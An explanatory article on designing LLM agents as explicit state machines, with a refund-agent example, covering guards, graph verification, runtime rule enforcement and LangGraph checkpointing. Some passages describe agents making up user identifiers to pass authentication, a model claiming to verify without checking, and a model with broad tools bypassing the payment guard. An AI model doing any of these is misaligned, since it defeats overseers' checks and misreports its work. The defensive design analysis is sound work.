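# Building LLM agents as explicit state machines: inspection, saved state and human control

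## What does it mean to build an LLM agent as a state machine?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An LLM agent uses such a model for a task that needs several steps, such as fixing a bug or answering a customer's complaint. The agent's code lets the model use tools (search a database, run a command, send an email) and feeds the results back so that the model can choose the next step. Most agents run as an agent loop, which repeats this cycle until the model stops calling tools.

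To build an agent as an explicit state machine, a developer defines in advance the stages a task can be in and the permitted moves between them, and the agent's code records the current stage. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of agent designs by Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), describes a practical shift in this direction, in which developers specify the transitions and models make local decisions. Developers who make the change usually want to see where a run stands, stop it for a person's decision, continue it after a crash, or return it to an earlier point. Some of these abilities depend on the declared stages, but others need only a saved copy of the run, which an ordinary agent loop can also produce.

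### The agent loop

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin describes the loop behind Codex CLI, the company's coding agent that runs on the user's own computer. Codex assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request to carry out an action, such as listing the files in a folder. After a tool call, Codex carries out the action, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt again. The loop ends when the model returns a message without a tool call.

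Codex sends the full history with each request, so the server doesn't need to store anything between requests and the model has only the transcript to work from. Suppose a shop uses an agent like this to handle refunds, and a customer asks for $120 back. After a few rounds, the transcript contains the customer's email, the order record and a remark by the model that the claim looks valid. No variable in the program records whether an employee has approved the refund or whether the money has been sent. The model has to work this out from the transcript on every round, and so does anyone who reads the log.

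The pattern goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), in which a model alternates between reasoning in words and acting. At each step, the model chooses its action based on a context containing all earlier observations and actions, plus the latest observation. *ReAct* introduced a second kind of action, the "thought", which adds text to the context but changes nothing outside the agent. The paper lists tracking progress as one use for thoughts, but the model may or may not write down its progress, and any record it does write is just more text in the transcript.

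Models sometimes lose track of where they are in a task. Yao and colleagues sorted failed runs on a question-answering test by hand and attributed 47% of them to reasoning errors. They also noted a frequent pattern in which the model kept repeating its earlier thoughts and actions and could not get out of the loop. Current models are far more capable than that 2022 model, but the program around them still has no separate record of where the task stands to check them against. In long runs, the transcript can also outgrow the model's context window (the most text it can handle at once), and Codex then replaces it with a shorter list of items. Bolin explains that one of these items is encrypted and preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation, so the user cannot read part of the record.

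### States, data and guards

A finite-state machine is a model of something that is always in exactly one of a finite number of states and moves between them by fixed rules. A subway turnstile is the usual example. When it is locked, a coin unlocks it and a push does nothing. When it is unlocked, a push lets one person through and locks it again, and another coin does nothing. Formally, the machine has a set of states, an initial state, a set of possible inputs, a transition function that gives the next state for each pair of state and input, and usually a set of final states. The model is useful because it discards so much history. Predicting what the next coin will do requires knowing only whether the turnstile is locked, regardless of how many people have gone through it.

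Real tasks involve quantities, which a pure finite-state machine handles badly because it needs a separate state for each value. Tracking refunds of up to $1,000 to the cent would take 100,000 states. An extended finite-state machine avoids this by keeping data separate from the control state. The control state is the named stage of the task, and the state data is everything else worth keeping, such as the refund amount, the order number and the messages so far. A transition can then have a guard, which is a condition on the data that must hold before the machine can take that transition.

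The shop's refund agent, built this way, has eight control states:

| State | What happens there | Where the run goes next |
|---|---|---|
| Read | The model works out what the customer wants | Find order |
| Find order | The agent looks up the order in the shop's database | Decide |
| Decide | The model judges whether the shop owes a refund | Review, if it does and the amount is over $100; Pay, if it does and the amount is $100 or less; Notify, if the model refuses |
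| Review | An employee looks at the case | Pay, Decide or Notify |
| Pay | The agent sends the money | Notify on success, Error on failure |
| Error | The agent records what went wrong | Find order |
| Notify | The agent tells the customer the outcome | End |
| End | The run is over | None |

The $120 refund goes from Read to Find order to Decide. There the guard "amount over $100" holds, so the next state is Review. The employee can approve the refund, refuse it, or send it back to Decide. A $40 refund would skip Review. The code that compares the amount with $100 does not read the customer's email, so pleading in the email cannot affect the comparison. But the amount has to be right. If the agent copies it from the order record, the guard is as reliable as the shop's database, but if the model extracts it from the email, misreading $120 as $12 sends the refund straight to Pay.

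Flat machines like this one become repetitive as they grow. Statecharts, an extension from the 1980s, reduce this repetition by letting states contain other states. If the shop wanted to let customers withdraw a request at any time before payment, the developer would have to add the same transition to Read, Find order, Decide and Review in the flat machine. In a statechart, the developer can put those four states inside a parent state and draw the transition once. *SHERPA* (2025), a framework that guides LLMs with nested machines, keeps a state's parents active while that state is active and applies the parents' transitions to it. Statecharts also allow parallel regions, each with its own current state. If a fraud check with three states ran alongside an independent order lookup with four, the developer would define seven states instead of the twelve possible combinations.

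### StateFlow's formal model

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *StateFlow*, applied this idea to LLM agents and gave it a formal definition. Their complaint about the agent loop was that it relies on the model to judge how far the task has got, and they thought it unrealistic to expect the model always to judge correctly. A StateFlow agent has six parts:

- S, a finite set of states, each standing for a stage of the task;
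- s₀, the initial state;
- F, the final states, a subset of S;
- Γ, the set of all possible messages, which can be prompts, responses from a model, or feedback from a tool;
- Ω, a set of output functions, each of which takes the history so far and produces one new message;
- δ, the transition function, which takes the current state and the history and gives the next state.

An output function can be a call to a model, a call to a tool, or a function that returns a fixed piece of text. Each state has its own list of output functions, and the agent runs through them in order on entering the state. In outline, the whole algorithm is this:

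```
history ← [task]
state ← s₀
turns ← 0
while state is not in F:
    for each output function f of state:
        history ← history + f(history)
    state ← δ(state, history)
    turns ← turns + 1
    if turns ≥ limit: stop
return state, history
```

The counter prevents an endless loop. (The line that raises it is missing from Wu and colleagues' printed pseudocode, which sets the counter to zero and then tests it on every round. Taken literally, the limit would never take effect.)

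One of Wu and colleagues' worked examples is an agent that answers questions by querying a database. Its states are Init, Observe, Solve, Verify, Error and End. In Init the agent always lists the tables. In Observe the model looks at what the tables contain, in Solve it writes a query, and in Verify it checks the result and submits it. Wu and colleagues worked out this order by studying a ReAct example that first queried a table that did not exist and then had to list the tables. Most transitions depend on simple text matches. An error message from the database sends the run to Error, where the model explores the tables again, and a successful query moves it from Solve to Verify.

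The model also gets a different instruction in each state, and these instructions stay out of the shared history. In the Solve state, it gets only the instructions it needs to write a query. The longest instruction has 400 tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes). The ReAct prompt that Wu and colleagues used for comparison has 2,043, as it had to cover the whole procedure.

In a textbook state machine such as a turnstile, the next state depends only on the current state and one input. In StateFlow, the transition function δ can also use the entire history. Where a text match would be too crude, Wu and colleagues let δ call a language model to decide, for example, whether the agent has solved the problem. The state diagram then still shows every state the run could enter next, but predicting which one requires predicting the model's judgment.

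The definition also determines what one has to save to stop a run and continue it later. Wu and colleagues note that a snapshot of a running StateFlow agent is a pair, the current state and the message history. For the $120 refund awaiting the employee's answer, the pair is the control state Review and the state data (the email, the order record, the amount and the model's verdict). "Review" alone does not identify the customer or the sum. If only the data were saved, someone would have to infer from the messages whether the employee had already answered, which is the same problem the agent loop has. A checkpoint is a saved copy of this pair.

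### Why "explicit" carries the weight

In one sense, every language model is a finite-state machine. Viriyasuthee (2026), in *Computability of Agentic Systems*, proves that a model with a finite context is equivalent in computing power to such a machine. To simulate a given finite-state machine, a model needs a context of only two tokens, one for the current state and one for the latest input, and a next-token rule that copies the machine's transition table. Conversely, a finite-state machine can simulate a model if it has a separate state for every sequence of tokens that fits in the context. When the model produces a token, the oldest token drops out of the context and the machine moves to the state for the resulting sequence. The number of states is finite because the vocabulary and the context are both finite.

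The theorem assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same context, which in practice means setting its randomness (the "temperature") to zero. Usually, the model draws each token at random from a probability distribution. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) covers this case. The states are the same, but each transition has a probability, which makes the system a Markov chain. The paper calculates that a model with a vocabulary of T tokens and a context of K tokens has on the order of T^K states. For GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, it puts the number of possible transitions at about 10^9632.

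Most of those sequences are gibberish. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) suggests a smaller estimate, T × b^(K−1), where b is the number of tokens that could plausibly come next at a given point. Even with b set at only 10 and a context of 2,048 tokens, this estimate still exceeds 10^2047, and current models accept far longer contexts.

So we learn almost nothing about an agent by calling it a finite-state machine. No one can draw a machine with 10^2047 states, attach a guard to one of its transitions, or point to the state in which the shop has approved a refund but not yet paid it. The refund agent's eight states are useful because people chose them, named them and can list them all. This explicit machine controls only the moves from one stage to the next. Inside Decide, the model's own enormous machine still turns the order into a verdict in ways the diagram does not show.

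The equivalence covers only a model and its context, but many agents also have memory outside their context, such as a file where they can write notes and read them back later. Viriyasuthee shows that with unbounded external memory of a suitable kind, an agent can compute anything a general-purpose computer can.

A state machine recovered from an agent's past runs falls between the astronomical machine and the declared one. *Automata from Agent Traces* (August 2026) extracts small state machines from the recorded runs of LLM agents by noting which step directly follows which. The extraction takes milliseconds, and the machines help predict an agent's next step and flag runs that are likely to fail. Agents that run as plain loops evidently settle into a modest number of recognisable stages. But a machine recovered from past runs only describes them. It would show that the shop's refunds over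 $100 have usually gone through Review, whereas the declared machine has no transition that lets such a refund skip Review.

### From fixed routes to a loop in disguise

Agents built as state machines can leave very different amounts of choice to the model. At one end of the range, ordinary code determines every transition, though a model may still write text or classify the request. LangChain, a company that makes open-source libraries for building agents, defines such systems with predetermined code paths as workflows and reserves the word "agent" for systems that define their own process.

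The model can choose the next step from options that the developer has declared. LangChain's *LangGraph* (2024) announces a library for building agents as graphs. The developer defines nodes, which are pieces of code that each do one step, and edges between them. An ordinary edge always leads to the same node. A conditional edge calls a function, which often uses a model, and looks up the result in a table that the developer has written to find the next node. If the table has entries only for "end" and "continue", the agent can take only those two paths.

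The refund agent mixes these methods. In Decide, the model determines whether the customer gets a refund, and code determines whether an employee must see the decision first. In Review, the employee chooses among the declared exits. *MarkovSim* (2026), an agent for engineering simulations, combines the methods differently. It runs a ReAct loop within each state, so the model can reason and call tools freely, but it follows a declared machine between states. The agent that carries out the plan moves from GENERATION to VERIFICATION, goes to REFINEMENT if a check fails, and enters ASK_HUMAN when it needs the engineer.

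At the far end, the graph has hardly any structure. LangChain's current guide, *Agents*, explains that the company's standard function for creating an agent builds a graph from a model node and a tools node. According to the reference page for *create_agent*, the model node calls the model. If the response contains tool calls, the tools node runs them and adds the results to the list of messages, and then the model runs again. The loop ends when a response contains no tool calls. This is the agent loop from Codex, drawn as two boxes with an arrow in each direction. A refund agent built this way has the same diagram as an agent that books flights. The diagram has no Review or Pay state, so you have to read the transcript to find out whether the employee has approved the refund.

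In LangChain's *Graph API*, the documentation for LangGraph's main interface, "state" means the shared data that nodes read and update. This is the state data of an extended state machine, while the control state is the node that runs next. A developer can therefore accurately describe an agent as a graph with typed state even if it is a plain loop.

Many workflow tools use directed acyclic graphs, in which no path returns to a node it has left. LangChain's earlier "chains" were acyclic, and the company built LangGraph because agents need cycles. The company's example is a program that searches documents and answers from what it finds. If the first search finds nothing useful, a chain has to answer anyway, while a graph with a cycle can try a better query. The refund agent has two cycles. The employee can send a case from Review back to Decide, and a failed payment leads through Error back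 to Find order. An acyclic version would need another copy of the repeated steps for each extra round the shop wanted to allow.

A state machine with cycles can run forever, so these systems set limits. Wu and colleagues allowed ten rounds of interaction in their database tests. Current versions of LangGraph stop by default after 10,007 super-steps, where a super-step is one round in which every node that is due runs. That limit will eventually stop a program stuck in a loop, but far too late to protect a shop whose agent retries a payment on every pass.

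### Paying once

Retrying is harmless in most of the refund agent's states. Looking up an order twice, for example, changes nothing. Pay is different because it has a side effect, which is a change an action makes outside the agent. Notify has one too, since the shop can't take back an email once it is sent.

Suppose the agent asks the payment provider to send $120. The provider sends the money, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The payment appears to the agent to have failed, so the run moves to Error, returns to Find order, and passes through Decide and Review to Pay again. If the agent then repeats the request, the customer receives $240, even though every transition was permitted.

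An action is idempotent if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. Marking an order as "refunded" is idempotent, but sending $120 is not. A developer can make the payment idempotent by attaching a unique key to the request, such as the refund case number, provided that the payment provider recognises the key and returns the first result instead of paying again. LangChain recommends that LangGraph users either use such keys or check before writing whether the change has already happened. The refund agent can check for an earlier payment in Find order, which it returns to after Error, but this only works if the database has recorded the payment by then. Neither method makes it easier to reverse a payment that has already gone out.

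### Three separate decisions

Declaring the refund agent's transitions, saving its state and requiring the employee's approval are three design choices, and a developer can make each without the others. A developer who uses LangGraph will probably make them together, because the step that checks the graph's structure is also where the developer attaches the component that saves checkpoints and sets any points at which a run should stop.

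Declaring the transitions means fixing which stage may follow which. A program can do this while keeping everything in memory, but a power cut would then erase the run. Saving the state means writing the run's data to durable storage. Codex's loop has no declared stages, but its whole history is a list of items that a program could store after every round and send again the next day. Placing human decisions means choosing where the run must wait for a person's answer. The shop could use a Review state for this, or keep the plain loop and require an employee to approve every call to the payment tool. LangChain listed a human step before tool calls among the changes that users of its standard agent loop had requested.

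This distinction matters when explaining why an agent improved. Suppose the shop moves its refund agent from a plain loop to an explicit state machine. If runs now survive a server restart, the improvement comes from saving the state, and the eight named stages may not have contributed. If the agent stops paying large refunds that no one has reviewed, the likely cause is the employee's approval, which the shop could also have added to the old loop.

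## What can be read and checked in the machine itself?

Unlike saved data and an approval step, declared stages let people see where each run is without interpreting a transcript, and give the developer a diagram that a program can search before the agent handles any requests.

Suppose the shop has 400 open refund cases and the manager wants to know how many are waiting for an employee. In the explicit machine, each run stores its control state in a variable, so the manager can count the runs in Review. With a plain loop, someone has to read all 400 transcripts and judge each one, or ask another model to do it.

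When the manager opens the $120 case, the machine shows that it is in Review and can go next to Pay, Decide or Notify. If the program has kept a copy of the data at every step, the manager can also see that the run went through Read, Find order and Decide, and what the amount and verdict were along the way. A plain loop with good logs can supply much of this history, because the log lists the tool calls and their results in order. But the loop has no list of permitted next states, since the model can call any of its tools on any round.

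### Searching the diagram before a run

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that checks the graphs of agents written in LangGraph and three other frameworks. The tool extracts the graph from the developer's code, so nobody has to redraw it. Most of the checks work by starting at a node, following every arrow and listing the nodes reached.

One example is an agent that sorts email. A developer adds a step that drafts replies to normal-priority messages but forgets to connect it to the step that sends them. The replies are never sent, and no error appears. A test that uses only urgent emails would miss the mistake, but a search of the graph finds it immediately and gives the path to the stuck step.

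Here are checks of this kind applied to the refund agent:

| Question | How a program answers it | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Can a run get to every state? | Follow all arrows from Read | Yes |
| Does every state except End have a way out? | Look for states with no outgoing arrow | Yes |
| Can a run get to End from every state? | Follow the arrows backwards from End | Yes |
| Does something limit the loops? | Look for a counter or a cap on each loop | No |
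| Does every path to Pay go through Review? | Delete Review and search again from Read | No |
| Can Pay happen twice in one run? | Search again, counting payments along the way | Yes |

A state can have an outgoing arrow and still have no path to the end of the workflow. In one of Xavier and colleagues' test workflows, brainstorming agents pass the turn around a circle that never leads to the end, so a backward search from the end reaches none of them.

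The refund agent has no such trap, so a run can finish, but it might not, because the payment could keep failing or the employee could keep sending the case back to Decide. To set a firm limit on these repeats, the developer has to add a counter to the state data and a guard such as "fewer than three attempts", or rely on the runtime's overall limit. Counting arrows also misses gaps between guards. If an order record has no amount, neither "over $100" nor "$100 or less" is true, and the run can get stuck in Decide even though Decide has three exits.

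Xavier and colleagues tried the tool on 18 workflows that they had written themselves, with 5 to 12 nodes each and some deliberate mistakes. Five contained structural faults, and the tool found them all. This shows that the search works, as expected of a standard algorithm, but it doesn't measure how often real agents have such faults. The checks are fast, taking about a tenth of a second for a graph of 5,000 nodes.

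LangChain's standard agent, which has a model node and a tools node, would also pass the first three checks in the table. Both nodes are reachable, both have a way out, and the run can always end. How informative the checks are depends on which stages the developer declared.

### Can a refund skip the employee?

The shop wants an employee to see every large refund before the money goes out. To check rules like this, Xavier and colleagues use a program that removes every human step from the graph and searches again from the start. If the search still reaches the sensitive tool, some path avoids the human steps; otherwise, every path to that tool includes one.

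With Review deleted from the refund agent, the search still goes from Read to Find order to Decide to Pay, so the check fails. It fails because the shop deliberately included a transition that sends refunds of $100 or less straight to Pay. Xavier and colleagues' program ignores guards and treats every transition as open, so it cannot distinguish a $40 refund that may skip Review from a $120 refund that may not. It never misses a path that the graph allows, but it sometimes reports a problem in a machine that works as intended.

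The safety of large refunds therefore depends on the guard, and to prove anything about the guard we have to include some of the data in the search again. A model checker is a program that explores every combination of control state and data that a system can reach. Here it needs only "large" and "small" rather than 100,000 different amounts, plus whether an employee has approved, which makes at most 8 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations. With a large amount, the only exits from Decide are Review and Notify, and only an approval leads from Review to Pay, so no run can reach Pay with a large amount and no approval.

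This proof holds whatever the model chooses. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes AgentVerify, a system that treats the language model as an oracle that might give any answer, inside a finite-state machine defined by the surrounding code. The rule then has to hold whichever exit the model picks.

But the proof is about a variable called "amount", and it covers the real money only if that variable comes from the shop's database and Pay sends exactly that sum. If the model misreads the amount in the customer's email, a large refund can go straight to Pay even though the proof is still valid. A model that writes the payment request in Pay could also enter the wrong amount.

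Models do get past checks in this way. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safety rules for agents. One of them tested agents on customer-service tasks with a layer that blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both safely and correctly, partly because the models made up user identifiers that got them past the authentication check. Nobody has yet replicated this study, but the weakness is the same as in the refund example, because even a strict guard can rely on data that the model supplied.

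A checker can also track where each value came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, build on CaMeL, a Google DeepMind defence against malicious instructions hidden in the text an agent reads. In CaMeL, one model writes a plan for the user's request as a short program, and a second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text. CaMeLoT turns the plan into a finite-state machine and labels each value with its source. A value that the program computes from several others gets the least trusted of their labels. One of the rules is:

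AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

"A" means on every path and "G" means at every step, so the rule forbids sending money at any point if the recipient or the amount comes from a tainted source. A model checker tests the plan against the rules before any tool runs. If the plan breaks a rule, the checker returns the offending path, and the first model uses a description of that path to try to repair the plan.

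CaMeLoT treats the output of outside tools as untrusted by default. The shop would have to declare its order database a trusted source before the refund agent could pay anyone, and the checker cannot test whether the database is trustworthy. CaMeLoT also shows that a developer doesn't have to draw the machine by hand, because here it comes from a plan that a model wrote for a single request.

### Can the agent pay twice?

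To answer this, a program can search the graph while counting payments. It starts at Read with a count of zero. The count becomes one at the first Pay, and two if the retry path through Error leads back to Pay. With eight control states and three possible counts (none, one, and two or more), the search visits at most 24 combinations. Xavier and colleagues use this construction for all their rules about the order of events, turning each rule into a small state machine that the program runs alongside the graph.

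The diagram thus shows that a second payment is possible, but whether it is a mistake depends on why the first one failed. The refund agent should retry a rejected payment but not one whose confirmation was lost, yet it sends both cases to the same Error state. A developer who noticed this path could split Error into two states and send payments with an unknown outcome to an employee, or to a step that checks the payment's status with the provider.

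A rule can easily miss the problem it was meant to prevent. Xavier and colleagues' rule language can express "after A, B must happen before A happens again". The shop might use this to require that the agent go through Find order between one Pay and the next. The refund agent satisfies this rule because Error always leads to Find order. It can still pay twice, because nothing forces Decide to use the lookup result. The shop needs a guard that allows Pay only if the lookup found no earlier payment.

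Even people who design rule languages can get this wrong. One of Xavier and colleagues' own sample policies, "Deploy approval", has this form, with deployment as A and approval as B. Read literally, it lets an agent deploy software first and get approval afterwards.

Dantas and colleagues consider writing rules the main bottleneck in the field. When GPT-4o translated task descriptions into a formal planning language on one benchmark, 96.1% of its translations had valid syntax, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. Newer models may do much better, but any wrong rule is dangerous because the checker reports no violations and people believe the agent is safe.

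### Rules without a diagram

A program can also enforce rules about the order of events while the agent runs, without declared stages. The shop could keep its plain loop and have a program check the history for an approval before every payment over $100. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, which translates such rules into logic and uses a solver to check them while the model is generating its next action. According to Dantas and colleagues, Agent-C raised GPT-5's compliance with the rules from 83.7% to 100%. The share of tasks it completed also rose, from 66.1% to 70.6%, because Agent-C generates a compliant alternative instead of only blocking the forbidden action.

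A runtime check cannot examine steps that the agent hasn't chosen yet. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security agent that must get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. If the plan contains no approval step, a runtime check stops the agent only after a long and expensive investigation. A check of the whole plan finds the missing step before the investigation starts.

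Checks before execution require a plan or graph that already exists, which limits where they can be used. In Dantas and colleagues' review, 15 of the 38 studies involve such checks, and most of these need a finite graph specified in advance. The verified systems in the review handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while a coding agent may take hundreds. The review gives seven of the field's nine main claims its lowest grade of certainty.

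### Two proposals for stronger guarantees

*GraphFlow* (2026), by Morris, Valles and Hosseini Ghomi of the company MedFlow, describes a system in which a workflow diagram would come with a mathematical proof. Each step has a precondition, which must hold when the step starts, and a postcondition, which must hold when it ends. The precondition of Pay might be that the amount is at most $100 or that an employee has approved. For every arrow, a proof checker would have to confirm that one step's postcondition guarantees the next step's precondition. The paper's theorem is that if a workflow starts with its precondition true and finishes, its postcondition is true at the end. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the workflow will finish.

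The theorem assumes that every action is deterministic and meets its own contract, and it applies only to diagrams without cycles or parallel branches. When a step depends on a model, a person or an outside service, the system records the result and takes it as given, without proving anything about the step. The theorem wouldn't cover the refund agent, which has two cycles. Even if the cycles were removed, the proof would assume away most of what could go wrong, because Read and Decide depend on a model, Review on an employee, and Pay and Notify on outside services. It would still be worth proving that every route into Pay requires either a small amount or an approval.

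Morris and colleagues report a year-long pilot at three clinics, in which 8,473 of 8,728 runs (97.08%) completed. A run counted as complete when one request to the clinic's health-records system went through, so the figure measures the reliability of that connection. The lowest rate, 88.9%, came from a clinic inside a larger organisation with complicated permissions. The pilot didn't test the proofs, because the prototype had none and the team was still developing the verification part when it published.

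The other proposal is Graph Harness, from Wei (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*. A planner, which may be a language model, writes the whole plan as a graph without cycles, and the plan cannot change while it runs. Every step v has a time limit τ_v and a maximum number of retries b_v, and waiting for a person has a time limit too. A step that has finished, failed for good or been cancelled never starts again. Because the plan has no cycles, there is always some unfinished step with nothing left to wait for, so the run keeps moving until every step has stopped. The total time is at most

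Σ τ_v × (b_v + 1)

over all the steps, plus the time limits for human answers. If Pay has a limit of 30 seconds and two retries, it takes at most 90 seconds. (Wei's proof also counts the changes of state, and this count leaves out the states that a step visits again on a retry. The number is still finite, so the conclusion stands.)

The guarantee is only that the run stops, possibly by failing. The three attempts at Pay could also send three payments, and Wei recommends tighter retry limits for steps with side effects. The bound covers one version of the plan, so it starts over if a failure leads to a new plan.

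Wei's second guarantee is about correctness. A step counts as done only when its output passes a check. If the check on step v is right with probability p_v and the checks' errors are independent, the chance that all the outputs are correct is at least the product of these probabilities. With ten steps and checks that are right 95% of the time, this is about 60%. Wei calls the shortfall the "validation gap". For a check on format, p_v is close to 1, but a model that judges whether a refund is justified could be wrong much more often. If the same model does several checks, its errors may not be independent. Wei has not built Graph Harness or run any experiments.

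### What the diagram leaves out

The data saved before and after Decide can help locate a mistake. If the order record was right when the run entered Decide and the verdict was wrong when the run left, the mistake happened in Decide. But the diagram does not show why the model reached that verdict, and the reason the model wrote down may not be the real one. In a design like MarkovSim, which runs a whole agent loop inside each state, the diagram does not show much of the agent's behaviour.

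A state's name records what the designer intended. A state called Verify may tell the model to check the result, and the model may reply that everything looks fine without checking anything. Names can also mislead programs. Xavier and colleagues' tool recognises human steps in LangGraph by looking for "human" in the node's name. It would mistake the shop's Review state for a model call, and a model call named "human_style_reply" for a human step. They plan to have the tool look instead for the markers that make LangGraph pause a run.

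The most serious gap arises when a node has broad tools. Suppose the developer gives Decide a command line so that the model can look up shipping records, and the payment password is on the same computer. The model can now send money from Decide without the run ever entering Pay, so the guard never applies, and the diagram looks the same as before. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) assumes the worst case, in which the model is an adversary that may attempt anything. It tries to verify only that the surrounding program keeps the model within its permitted tools.

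For the refund agent, then, only the code in Pay should have access to the payment password. The deletion test should look for every node that can send money, whatever its name. Some frameworks let an agent's graph change during a run. After a change, earlier checks are void until someone repeats them on the new graph.

### Machines recovered from past runs

*Automata from Agent Traces* recovers a state machine from recorded runs. It first reduces each message to a label, usually the name of the tool the agent called. It then arranges the label sequences in a tree, where runs share a branch until their labels differ. Finally, it merges all the points reached by the same label and drops most transitions that occurred only once. The resulting machine has one state per label plus a starting state, for a total of between 7 and 43 states on twelve public datasets.

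A state in this machine is just the last action the agent performed. If the shop recovered a machine from its agent's tool calls and found an arrow directly from "look up shipping" to "send money", it would know that something was paying customers from inside Decide.

The paper also tests whether these machines help to predict an agent's next step. A language model received the start of a run and had to name the next action. It did better on all eight datasets when given probabilities and likely continuations from the recovered machine than with Agent Workflow Memory, an earlier method that summarises successful runs as recipes. The gain ranged from 0.8 percentage points on airline customer service to 25.3 on a set of programming tasks, and was statistically significant on six of the eight datasets. It depended heavily on how the prompt presented the machine. On the retail dataset, a short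 list of likely next steps gave 65.1% correct, compared with 52.9% for the recipes and 52.2% when the prompt included the machine's whole graph. Without a language model, the machine's predictions are almost identical to those of a simple table of which action tends to follow which.

To predict failure, a classifier used features such as how often a run visited each state and how unusual its transitions were. Its score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one, where 0.5 is chance. The best score was 0.941, on telecom customer service. On SWE-agent, a set of runs by a coding agent, the score was 0.799, compared with 0.720 for simpler statistics such as the run's length and its mix of actions.

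These scores use complete runs. The paper's runtime monitor works while the agent is still running and flags a run that keeps looping. On SWE-agent, it does so after 32% of the run on average. It catches 95.5% of the failing runs, and 85.9% of the runs it flags do fail. But 84.3% of all runs in this dataset fail, so a monitor that flagged every run would be right almost as often and would get a slightly higher combined score (0.914 against 0.904). The percentages also imply that the monitor flags about 84% of the runs that would have succeeded, so using it to stop runs automatically would lose most of the successful ones.

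## How does a runtime save an agent's state?

The employee who has to approve the $120 refund may not look at it until next week. Until then, the shop can save the run and stop the agent's program. Another process can continue the run later, perhaps on a different computer. The runtime, the software that runs an agent's nodes, handles this.

A runtime can't easily save a program in the middle of a function, because the program's position and temporary variables exist only in that process's memory. *Building LangGraph* (Campos, 2025) explains that LangGraph therefore divides an agent into discrete steps and saves checkpoints that any machine can load. An agent written as one big loop can also have checkpoints and pauses for a person if it keeps its progress in a list of messages, as Codex's does. Campos's claim that such an agent can't have them is true of loops that keep their progress in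 local variables. LangGraph also has a second interface, for agents written as ordinary functions. According to LangChain's *Backward compatibility*, a guide to changing agents already in use, the runtime saves the result of each call that the developer has marked as a task. With either interface, the program needs boundaries between steps where the runtime can save.

### One super-step

LangGraph's execution algorithm comes from Pregel, a Google system for computing on very large graphs. Pregel follows the bulk synchronous parallel model, in which all workers finish one round before any starts the next. Campos says the algorithm was chosen because it allows cycles and because the timing of parallel nodes can't change the result. An early precursor to LangGraph had behaved unpredictably when nodes ran at the same time.

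LangGraph keeps the state data in channels. A channel holds one named value, such as the refund amount or the list of messages, and has a version that goes up whenever a node updates the value. Each node subscribes to one or more channels. In outline, the algorithm is this:

```
repeat:
    due ← nodes with a subscribed channel that changed since they last ran
    if due is empty or steps ≥ limit: stop
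    run all nodes in due in parallel, each on its own copy of the data
    for each of these nodes, in a fixed order:
        merge its updates into the channels
    raise the version of every updated channel
    save a checkpoint
```

LangGraph compares channel versions to find the nodes that are due. Let V(c) be the current version of channel c, and let S(n, c) be the version that node n read when it last ran. Node n is due when V(c) > S(n, c) for at least one channel it subscribes to.

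In a graph with declared edges, every node has a hidden control channel for its incoming edges. When Decide sends the refund to Review, LangGraph writes to Review's control channel. This creates a new version of the channel that Review has not yet processed, so Review runs in the next round. Pay's control channel has not changed, so Pay does not run, even though the amount it needs is already available.

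LangGraph therefore computes the control state from the versions instead of storing a name such as "Review" in a single variable. When nodes run in parallel, the control state is a set of several nodes.

Rounds can slow an agent down. Suppose one node in the refund agent looks up the order in 2 seconds while another takes 40 seconds to check for fraud. A third node that needs only the order record must still wait the full 40 seconds, because the next round can't start until every node in the current one has finished.

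### Two nodes that add to one list

Suppose the order lookup and the fraud check both add a note to the same list. LangChain's *LangGraph runtime* explains that nodes can't see each other's updates until the next step, so both nodes start with the same one-item list:

```
before:              ["claim received"]
order lookup adds:   ["order found"]
fraud check adds:    ["no earlier claims"]
after:               ["claim received", "order found", "no earlier claims"]
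```

If each node overwrote the list with its own version, one of the new notes would disappear. To prevent this, the developer gives the channel a reducer, a function that combines the current value with an update. Here the reducer joins two lists. LangGraph applies it to one node's note and then to the other's, in an order that doesn't depend on which node finished first. The resulting list is the same on every run, but the fraud check's note may come after the lookup's even if the fraud check finished first.

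With this reducer, a node must return only its new note. If both nodes returned the whole list with their note at the end, "claim received" would appear three times in the result.

A channel without a reducer keeps only the last value written to it, which suits a field like the refund amount. If two nodes write to such a channel in the same super-step, LangGraph stops with an error, because it has no rule for choosing between the two values.

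### Why two nodes produce four checkpoints

LangChain's *Checkpointers* works through a graph that goes from the start to node A, then to node B, then to the end. Its state has a text field called foo, which each node overwrites, and a list called bar, to which each node appends. One run leaves exactly four checkpoints:

| Step | What has just happened | foo | bar | Next node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
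| −1 | The input has arrived | not set | empty | start |
| 0 | LangGraph has put the input into the channels | "" | empty | A |
| 1 | A has run | "a" | "a" | B |
| 2 | B has run | "b" | "a", "b" | none |

In LangGraph, a straight line of n nodes produces n + 2 checkpoints, unless the developer has configured LangGraph to save only when the run stops. The two extra checkpoints come from the input, which LangGraph handles in a separate step. The end of the graph runs no code and adds no checkpoint.

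Each checkpoint contains the channel values, their versions, and the versions each node has seen. LangGraph uses these to work out which nodes run next. A developer who loads a checkpoint also gets the names of those nodes, the time, the step number, and any error or unanswered question. Each checkpoint includes a reference to the one before it, so they form a chain.

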